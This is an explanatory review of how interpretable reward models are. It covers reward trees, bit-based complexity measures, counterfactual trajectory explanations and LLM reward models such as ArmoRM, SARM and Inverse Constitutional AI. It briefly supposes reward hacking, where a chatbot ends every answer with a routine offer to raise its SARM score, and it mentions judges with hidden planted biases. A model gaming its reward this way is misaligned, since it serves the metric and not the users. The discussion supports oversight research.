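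In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack and colleagues (2019) counted the operations a person must carry out to run a model by hand. About 1,000 participants worked out the outputs of decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks, then said what the output would be after a small change to the input. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

Counting operations makes trees and weighted sums comparable. The delivery robot's tree takes one to three comparisons per step, while a linear reward with three features always takes three multiplications and two additions. The aircraft networks take more than 70,000 multiplications. But the count covers only the work of getting an answer, not the work of judging whether the rule behind it is good.

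In the experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people predicted apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting a sizeable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

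Those mistakes were bad predictions for particular apartments, not wrong rules planted in a model, so the result doesn't directly measure how well people can audit a model. But it gives a reason to doubt that someone who can trace a reward tree perfectly will also find its faults.

A tree used as a policy would be easier to relate to these experiments, because its leaves contain actions. Unlike the reader of a reward tree, anyone who follows the path correctly knows what the agent will do next.

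### Measuring an explanation in bits

Sanneman and colleagues replaced leaf count with two measures from information theory and tested both on people. They studied abstractions, which divide cases into groups and give each group one reward, as a reward tree does when it sorts steps into leaves.

Complexity is the number of bits of information that the groups keep about the original cases. The general formula is the mutual information I(X; Z), where X is the case and Z is its group. If every case belongs to exactly one group, the formula simplifies to

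I(X; Z) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of cases in group k. One group has a complexity of 0 bits, two equal groups have 1 bit, and eight equal groups have 3 bits. Unequal groups have fewer bits because a reader can usually guess which group a case is in.

Distortion is the error left when someone predicts a case's reward from its group alone. It is the mean squared difference between each case's true reward and its group's average reward, which is the best single prediction for the group.

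The next table shows both measures computed over the 20 steps in trajectories X and Y. Leaf A holds one of these steps, B holds six, C holds 13 and D holds none.

| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All leaves separate | 1.14 | 0 |
| A merged with B | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| A merged with C | 0.88 | 2.28 |
| B merged with C | 0.29 | 1.85 |
| Everything in one group | 0 | 3.59 |

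Merging A with C is a poor choice because merging B with C gives lower complexity and lower distortion. The other groupings each offer a different compromise. An algorithm can search for good compromises by maximising

I(Y; Z) − λ I(X; Z)

where Y is the reward, I(Y; Z) is the number of bits that the groups keep about it, and λ is the price of each bit of complexity. This is the information bottleneck method. A higher price leads to fewer, broader groups, and the method tends to put cases with similar rewards together.

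Like explanation fidelity, both measures depend on the choice of cases. Changing leaf D's reward from −2 to +100 would not change any number in the table, because X and Y never enter that leaf.

Complexity in bits also does not depend on the shape of the groups. A 5 × 5 grid split into two columns on the left and three on the right has a complexity of 0.97 bits, and the same grid coloured as a chessboard has 1.00. However, a tree that splits on horizontal and vertical position needs two leaves for the first pattern and 25 for the second. People can take in either pattern at a glance on a heat map, so the best measure of size depends on whether they are looking at a heat map or reading a tree.

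### Results with heat maps

In the grid experiment, participants saw two kinds of reward. One peaked at +1 on a single square and fell steadily with distance from it. The other gave each square a random value between −1 and +1. In the colour experiment, the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained, varying either smoothly or in eight steps with different values. The researchers set all these rewards themselves rather than learning them from human labels.

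Good heat maps have low distortion when their complexity is high, so the effects of distortion and complexity are hard to tell apart. Maps of irrelevant quantities, such as horizontal position, helped to separate them. Each experiment had five levels of complexity, from one region to eight, for each of three target quantities.

The researchers calculated Spearman correlations, which compare the order of two sets of values. The table gives the correlations for the ranking and demonstration tasks described earlier and for reported workload.

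| Reward | Ranking score and distortion | Demonstration score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colour, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colour, stepped | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The two grid results for workload look very different, but with 45 participants the approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.28 to 0.71 for the random grid and −0.07 to 0.49 for the smooth one. They overlap, so the data don't show that the relationship was really weaker on the smooth grid. (The colour experiment's p-values for workload, 0.06 and 0.11, appear to be one-sided. Two-sided values would be about twice as large.)

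A second analysis combined both rewards in each experiment and allowed for differences between participants. It found a significant effect of complexity on workload in both experiments. In the grid experiment, the fitted lines were

ranking score = 0.35 − 0.92 × distortion

demonstration score = 1.02 − 2.19 × distortion

workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity

Raising the distortion by 0.1 lowered the ranking score by about 0.09 and the demonstration score by about 0.22. Going from one region to four equal ones adds 2 bits and raises the predicted workload by 67 points. If the workload score is the sum of six ratings, the increase is about 11 points per rating.

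In the colour experiment, each bit raised workload by 39.4 points, and each 0.1 of distortion lowered the ranking score by 0.07. Demonstration scores also fell as distortion rose, but not significantly (p = 0.12). Sanneman and colleagues suggest that lucky guesses, the extra step of turning the chart into a route, and trouble telling similar colours apart may have contributed.

The strong correlations for ranking may arise largely because distortion measures how faithful an explanation is to the reward, rather than how hard the explanation is to understand. A participant who reads a heat map perfectly will rank the squares as the map shows them, so if the map is wrong about the reward, the ranking will be wrong too.

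When a reward tree trains the agent directly, a reader who sees the whole tree sees the exact reward for every step, so the distortion is zero whether the tree has four leaves or 400. Distortion can help compare simplified versions of a tree, but it can't show which of two complete trees people will understand better.

Complexity can differ between complete trees, but the main analyses tested its effect on workload, not on understanding. They don't show whether people understand a simpler map better than a more complex one that is equally accurate. The study supports using bits to predict effort, at least for heat maps, but doesn't show whether the extra effort causes mistakes.

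Even the relationship between complexity and workload may not be a straight line. Sanneman and colleagues point out that oversimplifying an explanation could make it harder to interpret. They suggest that designers decide how much workload users can accept, find the corresponding complexity, and choose the explanation with the lowest distortion at that level. The figure of 33.5 points per bit comes from coloured squares, so it would need to be measured again for trees.

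In both experiments, ranking scores correlated more strongly with distortion for the smooth reward than for the irregular one. The researchers take this as some evidence that smooth rewards suit abstraction better, because neighbouring cases form natural groups. If so, two equally complex reward models could differ in how well people learn them from a simplified account.

### Explaining a reward with counterfactual trajectories

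Human experiments are slow, so some researchers have tried training a program to stand in for human readers. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Jan Wehner, Frans Oliehoek and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert used such a program to compare ways of explaining a neural network reward model.

A counterfactual trajectory explanation consists of two short pieces of behaviour that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. In the earlier example of a corridor blocked for three steps, the pair would show the delivery robot squeezing past, with an average reward of 0.25 over four steps, and waiting, with an average of −0.25. A viewer could see from this pair that squeezing past is rewarded more, but would need other pairs to tell whether the penalty for closeness is too small or the penalty for waiting is too large.

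The number of possible pairs is huge. Wehner and colleagues scored each candidate on six criteria and combined the scores into a weighted sum. The table lists the criteria and shows how each one's weight related to the trained reader's success when the more thorough of their two search methods chose the pairs.

| Criterion | What it favours | Relation to the reader's success |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward | Strongest |
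| Proximity | Two similar pieces of behaviour | Moderate |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown | Moderate |
| State importance | Starting points where the policy strongly prefers some actions | Moderate |
| Realisticness | Counterfactuals with a high reward compared with the original | Moderate |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | None or slightly negative |

Some criteria conflict. Longer and less similar trajectories can have larger differences in reward, so validity pulls against both sparsity and proximity.

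The more thorough method, Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization, tries many possible sequences of actions and focuses the search on those that score well. It took about 15 seconds per explanation. The simpler method, Deviate and Continue, makes the agent depart from its original path for three steps and then follow its usual policy. It took about five seconds, while a baseline that acted at random took a fraction of a second.

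The test used a simulated burning building with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. The true reward was 10 for each person saved and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher. The researchers trained an agent on this reward, recorded 1,000 of its trajectories, and fitted a neural network reward model to them. The model thus learned from a simulated expert's demonstrations rather than from preference labels.

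### A trained model as the reader

The simulated reader was a separate neural network with four layers. It received 46 measurements of each trajectory, such as the number of people saved and the average distance to the nearest person. After training on 800 explanations, it predicted the average reward of unseen trajectories and the difference in reward between paired trajectories.

*Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) reports the correlations between the reader's predictions and the learned rewards. The mixed test contained explanations from all three methods.

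| Explanations used for training | Unseen explanations from the same method | Mixed test: difference in reward | Mixed test: single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization | At least 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Deviate and Continue | At least 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Random | At least 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

A test with only the familiar kind of explanation would have made random explanations look excellent. The mixed test showed that the reader had learned little from them that applied elsewhere. A study with people could mislead in the same way if its test questions closely resembled its examples.

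Even the best reader's correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including too few training examples, measurements that left out important details, and a noisy reward model that often gave different rewards to similar situations. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the explanation lacked the information.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the reader. When the researchers replaced the network with a linear model, Deviate and Continue outperformed Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization. The linear model did poorly with every method (correlations were between about 0.1 and 0.4), so the researchers treat this as fairly weak evidence against their first result. It still shows that the best explanation for one kind of reader may not be the best for another, and a person differs from both models more than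 the models differ from each other.

Trajectory length probably affects people and the network differently. The network gained little or nothing from higher weights on short trajectories, but Wehner warns against assuming the same of people. A network can use dozens of measurements at once, while a person can keep only a few in mind. The network also received 46 ready-made measurements that a person would have to notice on the screen, and it was trained on 800 pairs, which would take a person more than 13 hours at one minute per pair.

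If a simulated reader learns from explanations to predict rewards in unfamiliar cases, the explanations must contain usable information about the reward. Researchers can also use simulated readers to discard poor explanations before recruiting participants. However, a simulated reader can't reproduce people's workload, attention, prior beliefs or misreadings.

A simulated reader lacks even this use for a complete reward tree, because a program that follows the tree's questions will get every reward right, whatever the tree's size. Its score will be the same for a clear tree and a confusing one. To tell them apart, a simulated reader would need human weaknesses, such as the 2% error rate assumed earlier, and only data from people could show how large those weaknesses are.

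*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes an experiment in which participants used decision trees to identify cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests. The researchers correlated participants' comprehension with the characteristics of the trees, then trained a model to predict comprehension from a tree and used it to choose between trees. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, understanding and classification improved significantly. The model is a better basis for a proxy than leaf count alone because it was built from readers' measured comprehension and tested on a second problem. However, both problems involved classifying patients, so a model for reward trees would need its own experiments.

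### Which measures can stand in for a human test

A measure of size or form is useful when it matches the work a task requires. The pairings below are a proposal based on these experiments, and none has been tested on learned reward trees.

| Measure | Reasonable proxy for | Poor proxy for |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions on a path | Difficulty of tracing one step | Difficulty of checking the whole tree |
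| Total questions along a trajectory | Difficulty of predicting a return | Understanding why the agent acts as it does |
| Number of leaves | Amount of material in a full audit | Difficulty of one question, or the chance of finding a fault |
| Complexity in bits | Workload of reading a heat map | Accuracy of the reader's answers |
| Distortion | Limits on what a simplified account can teach | Differences between complete trees |
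| Simulated reader's score | Presence of usable information | People's ability to extract it |

Authors who can't run a human test could report the number of leaves, the longest path, and the average path length, with the average weighted both by leaf and by recorded step. They could also list the features that need a definition. These figures take minutes to calculate and would let readers compare a balanced tree with a chain. Authors should describe them as measures of size and name the task they have in mind, since "comprehensible" covers tasks as different as looking up one reward and finding a missing rule.

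No measure in the table is a reasonable proxy for how well a reader understands the policy. If leaf A in the delivery robot's tree changed from −5 to −14, the robot would wait up to five steps instead of two for a person to move. The tree would have the same leaves, paths and complexity, and a reader would have to repeat the calculation to find out that the robot's behaviour had changed.

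## Readable reward models for language models

Developers also use reward models to train chatbots. Each preference label compares two answers to the same prompt. The reward model is usually a large language model whose final layer outputs one number for the whole answer. Readers don't have to add up rewards over many steps, as they do with a robot, but they can't see how the model computed the number.

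### Why trees do not carry over directly to text

A reward tree can test whether a robot's speed is under 0.2 m/s because speed is a measurement with a name and a unit. A language model's answer is a string of words, and checking for a single word, such as "not", reveals little about the answer's quality. The model converts each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers (4,096 in one common size of model), but these numbers have no names. A test that compared one of them with a threshold would be as hard to understand as a test of one pixel.

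Designers could define features of text by hand, as engineers did for the jets. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* notes that earlier reward learning typically relied on either hand-designed features or deep networks. Word count is easy to compute, but judging correctness or politeness requires reading the answer, which usually takes another neural network. Readable reward models for text therefore tend to have two parts. A network turns the text into named quantities, and a simpler rule turns those quantities into a score or a choice between two answers.

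### Trees over attribute scores

Li (2025), in a post for the RLHFlow project, built a decision tree on five attribute scores. The attributes come from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Li retrained the last layer of Skywork, a reward model with 27 billion parameters, to predict these ratings, then fitted a tree to people's choices between pairs of answers. Each question in the tree compares the two answers on one attribute, and each leaf gives the share of training pairs in which people preferred the first answer. No path has more than three questions, so the tree has at most eight leaves.

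A reader can follow every verdict through these questions but can't easily check the scores that go into them. The first question separates pairs whose predicted helpfulness differs by about 0.03. Human raters used whole numbers, so this gap is about 3% of the smallest difference they could record. HelpSteer2 also defines helpfulness as the overall helpfulness of an answer, which is close to what people judge when they choose the better one. So learning that the more helpful answer usually wins doesn't tell a reader what made it helpful.

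The trees are more informative for comparing judges. Li asked 34 language models to choose between answers from the same dataset, dropped those whose choices depended heavily on the order of the answers, and fitted a tree to each of the rest. The trees for people and for GPT-4o both start with helpfulness, then correctness, while the tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, starts with verbosity. A developer who wanted to replace human labellers with Llama-3.1-8B could see this bias immediately from its tree.

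The tree takes the differences between two answers as input, so it may not produce a consistent ranking. For example, a simple tree might pick the more helpful answer if the gap in helpfulness is above 0.3, and the more correct one otherwise.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Q | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| R | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The tree ranks answer Q above P and R above Q on correctness, but P above R on helpfulness. Each comparison is easy to explain, but giving each answer a single score could not reproduce all three. This would make it hard to train a chatbot on the tree, since reinforcement learning normally needs one score per answer.

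### Weights that change with the prompt

Li's method of predicting ratings comes from ArmoRM, an earlier model built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) present it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM predicts 19 attributes and computes their weighted sum. A second network, called the gate, sets the weights based on the prompt. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights would be too rigid, because safety should count for a lot when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer but for very little in a maths problem.

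A simplified model with two attributes shows what this does to a reader's understanding.

| | Correctness | Detail | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | **3.35** | 2.75 |
| Answer 2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.18 | **3.10** |

Answer 1 wins if the weight on correctness is above about 0.77, and answer 2 wins if it is lower. Without the weight, someone who knows both attributes and all four attribute scores still can't tell which answer the model will score higher. The delivery robot's tree also gives speed a different effect in different situations, but a reader can see from its questions exactly when the effect changes. ArmoRM's weights come from a gate with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, so a reader can look up the weights for one prompt but has no rule for working them out for the next.

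Without knowing the weights, a reader can be certain of the verdict only when one answer is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on at least one that carries weight. With 19 attributes, this is probably rare when two answers are close in quality.

The model also adjusts the attribute scores before adding them up. Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores rose with verbosity, so the model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each. If an answer scores 3.5 for correctness and 3 for verbosity, and the multiple is 0.2, the model adds 3.5 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.9 to the sum. The 2.9 therefore reflects both correctness and verbosity, and a reader could mistake it for a plain correctness score. The researchers chose the multiples so that the adjusted scores had no correlation with verbosity in one reference dataset, but the correlation could return on other kinds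 of prompt.

Named outputs do not seem to make the network underneath more orderly. *reward-lens* (2026) compares ArmoRM with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model by finding the layer at which the gap between two answers' scores reaches half its final size. This point was consistently about 90% of the way through Skywork's layers, while in ArmoRM it came earlier on average but varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's gated design, although the two models' training data also differed.

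### Features found inside the network

Attribute scores require many ratings and cover only attributes that someone thought of. A sparse autoencoder finds features without ratings. It is a small network that converts the numbers inside a language model into a much longer list of almost all zeros, and learns to reconstruct the original numbers from that list. Researchers hope each entry in the list will respond to a single idea.

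Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made such features part of a reward model called SARM. They kept the first half of a Llama 3 model, attached a sparse autoencoder to its middle layer and trained a weighted sum of the features as the reward:

r = Σ_i w_i z_i

Here z_i is how active feature i is at the end of the answer, and w_i is the feature's weight, which is the same for every prompt. The settings imply that the larger version of the model has 65,536 features, with at most 192 active for any one answer.

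The weighted sum is the reward itself, so a reader who has all of it can see exactly how the features produced the score. The feature names are less reliable. GPT-4o wrote them after training by looking at passages that activated each feature, and the reward model does not use them. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations", but the passages that activate it include a routine offer to answer further questions. A chatbot trained on this reward might raise its score by ending every answer with such an offer. A passage about reusable computer code appears as an example of both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some features may have no clear meaning.

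*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a feature that responds to mathematical symbols. Another responds to words such as "think", "formula" and "must", but also to common function words, and the paper calls its interpretation suggestive rather than definitive. It does not claim that either feature causes the model's reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a feature could control the reward. They chose the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety prompts rose, while scores for everything else hardly changed. The rise was almost guaranteed, because a larger positive weight must raise the score wherever the feature is active. The lack of change elsewhere is better evidence that the feature is specific to safety.

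Sparse autoencoders can also explain an existing reward model. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related features in a trained reward model, then uses those features to corrupt or clean up preference data.

### Principles recovered from preference data

Other researchers skip the reward model and describe the human choices it would learn from. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For each pair of answers, they subtract one embedding from the other, then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair.

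A language model then describes each feature from five pairs that strongly activate it. A second model uses the description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate with the feature's activity. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for answer length.

The results are short and specific. On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold text raise it by 19. Clear descriptions can still mislead, though. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers the chance by 34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs of answers and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, but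 someone who read only the description might think the labellers didn't care about the environment.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) recovers written principles from people's choices between pairs of answers. A language model reads the pairs and proposes rules that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each rule predicts the human choices. The rules that predict best form a list called a constitution, which another language model can use to judge new answers.

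Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features or principles per dataset from each. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles covered the LMArena users' dislike of refusals. However, some principles remained significant when they combined both sets, so the two methods can complement each other.

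A principle can be significant but help little in predicting a single choice. Findeis and colleagues found that a rule to select the overly long answer matched about 57% of the LMArena choices to which it applied. They also warn that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that none of them proves what the labellers were thinking.

### Rubrics and the models that apply them

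Written principles can provide the reward for training. In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model gives feedback on answers according to a list of principles, and developers use the feedback to train a chatbot. Rubrics are more detailed, and a judge model uses them to check an answer against several criteria and add up the points.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives 3 points for the correct dose, 1 for mentioning side effects and 1 for plain language. Anyone can read this rubric, but people and the neural network that applies it may score the same answer differently. If an answer gives the right dose in plain language and adds that the pills "may upset your stomach", a person would probably give it 5 points. The network might give it 4 because it doesn't count the phrase as a side effect, and the reader can't inspect the network.

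When a list of principles doesn't assign points, the judge also has to set the weights. "Prefer correct answers" and "prefer detailed answers" conflict for the two answers in the earlier example, so the judge has to weigh one principle against the other. ArmoRM's gate does much the same, but the judge doesn't report its weights.

Findeis and colleagues' experiments show that a constitution's effect depends heavily on the model that judges with it. They reversed all the labels in a set of human preferences, so that the worse answer counted as better, and had GPT-4o write a constitution from 65 of the reversed pairs. On new pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels with the constitution and 27% without it. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitution. Someone who read only the constitution could not have predicted this difference between the models.

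Training worsens the problem because the chatbot learns what the judge accepts, even if the rubric's author intended something else. In the experiments on rubric-based training described earlier, researchers planted biases such as a reward for self-praise. If the judge has such a bias, reading the rubric will not reveal it.

### Accuracy against ordinary reward models

RewardBench is a set of tests that measures how often a reward model gives the better answer a higher score. By early 2025 the leading models all scored near the top, with only 2.3 points between first and twelfth place in Li's table. RewardBench 2 is harder, and one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that scores 93.1 on RewardBench scores 71.8 on it.

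| Readable model | Benchmark | Its score | Ordinary reward model | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | RewardBench | 89.0 | Its own starting model | 83.6 |
| Li's tree, 27 billion parameters | RewardBench | 95.4 | Skywork, same size | 94.3 |
| Li's tree, 8 billion parameters | RewardBench | 94.5 | Skywork, same size | 93.1 |
| ArmoRM | RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | Skywork, 8 billion | 71.8 |
| SARM, 4 billion parameters | RewardBench 2 | 73.6 | Skywork, 8 billion | 71.8 |

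(ArmoRM's figures on the old benchmark include an extra category that Li's leave out, so the rows are not comparable with each other.)

The readable models usually score higher, but this doesn't show that readability improves accuracy. ArmoRM and Li's trees learned from detailed ratings as well as from choices between answers, and the extra data may explain their gains. SARM is a better test because it learned only from Skywork's public preference data. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its sparse autoencoder with an untrained layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4, so the learned features evidently helped. SARM's lead over Skywork comes largely from questions with several acceptable answers. On safety, SARM scored 91.3 and Skywork scored 94.2.

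These models also keep almost all the complexity of a large network beneath the readable part. Movva and colleagues' short lists of features lose more accuracy. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair in which the first answer won above one in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5, and the features averaged 0.672 over five datasets, against 0.766 for an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters. The loss was small on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but large on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers (0.587 against 0.789). They had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, where text embeddings would probably do badly.

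Only roughly a third of this loss comes from reducing the embeddings to a few readable features, since predictions from the full embeddings averaged about 0.70. Letting the effect of an answer depend on the prompt raised the AUC of embedding-based predictions by less than 0.01 on average, though by 0.027 on HH-RLHF. Fixed weights, which are easier to understand than ArmoRM's gate, may therefore predict nearly as well on many datasets.

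There is less evidence about written principles. Findeis and colleagues report that their constitutions beat a reward model fine-tuned on the same few examples, but they expect that a reward model trained on plenty of data might do better. In Zhang and colleagues' table, the RewardBench 2 scores of language models used directly as judges range from 64.9 for GPT-4o to 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Those scores reflect the models' general ability to judge answers, not how well they follow a particular rubric.

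### Rating a label and predicting a verdict

Movva and colleagues asked three machine learning researchers from outside their team whether each of 47 feature descriptions would help them understand people's preferences, and whether it was clear enough that they could easily decide if an answer had the feature. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful. But the raters did not have to apply the descriptions to any answers or predict which answer would win. A person could find "uses an informal tone" clear without knowing how much it matters relative to other features.

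The researchers also compared the features with explanations that labellers had written for 5,000 of their choices. In 60.4% of cases, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This suggests that the features capture reasons people recognise, although the researchers used a language model to judge the matches.

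In a larger test, *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) had people correct a model of their own preferences. A language model first suggested ten dimensions for each topic, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. In one study, 450 people made 20 choices about which of two actions was more ethical, and in the other, 449 people made 20 choices between films. After each choice, some participants saw the model's inferences about them on three of the dimensions. They could keep each inference, remove it, or change its level on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love".

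The researchers then compared a model that used these edits with one that learned from the choices alone. Participants also said which model's written summary of their preferences they liked better. A positive number in the last column means the model with edits did better.

| Subject | Type of edit | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for its summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
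| Moral dilemmas | Change the level | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the level | +2.6 | +1.37 |

People could evidently use the descriptions to correct the model in three of the four cases. In the fourth, they clearly preferred a summary that came with no gain in accuracy. These participants were also checking claims about their own tastes, an advantage that an auditor of a chatbot's reward model lacks. They rated the model's predictions after seeing them and never had to work out what it would predict.

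Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their method to chatbot answers, but without participants. The 15 dimensions it found captured 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. A short list of named dimensions may therefore leave out more when the options are long texts.

None of the papers on ArmoRM, Li's trees, SARM or Inverse Constitutional AI describes a test in which people predicted a model's verdicts. Researchers could adapt the preference task described earlier by showing participants the attributes, features or rubric along with pairs of new answers, including some on which the model's verdict differs from most people's.

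### The case for partly readable models

A defender of these designs can reply that users rarely need to predict every verdict. Wang and colleagues give the example of a score that depends 60% on length and 40% on helpfulness. A developer who sees those figures can tell that the model favours long answers and can change the weights. ArmoRM can also provide the 19 attribute scores and 19 weights behind any score that someone wants to contest.

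The strongest support comes from Movva and colleagues, who corrected labels in LMArena's preference data. They found that users voted against refusals, and that many of the losing answers had correctly refused harmful requests. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was most active and trained an ordinary reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores did not get significantly worse. Earlier research had already found that training on LMArena data made models less safe, but the researchers used the feature's description to find the particular labels that needed changing.

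The defence of written principles is that a capable judge follows them fairly well, even against its own tendencies. GPT-4o's 27% agreement with the reversed labels means that it agreed with about 73% of the original ones. With the reversed constitution, its agreement with the reversed labels rose to 66%, not far below that 73%. Anthropic's Claude models also followed the constitution better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, though with some loss, so GPT-4o was not the only model that could use the text. Newer judges may follow such lists more closely.

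This evidence addresses only part of the objection. Findeis and colleagues measured whether a judge's choices matched the labels, but a judge can match two thirds of the labels while reading some of the principles quite differently from a person. To check for such differences, researchers would have to give people and the judge the same constitution and the same pairs of answers, then compare their choices one principle at a time.
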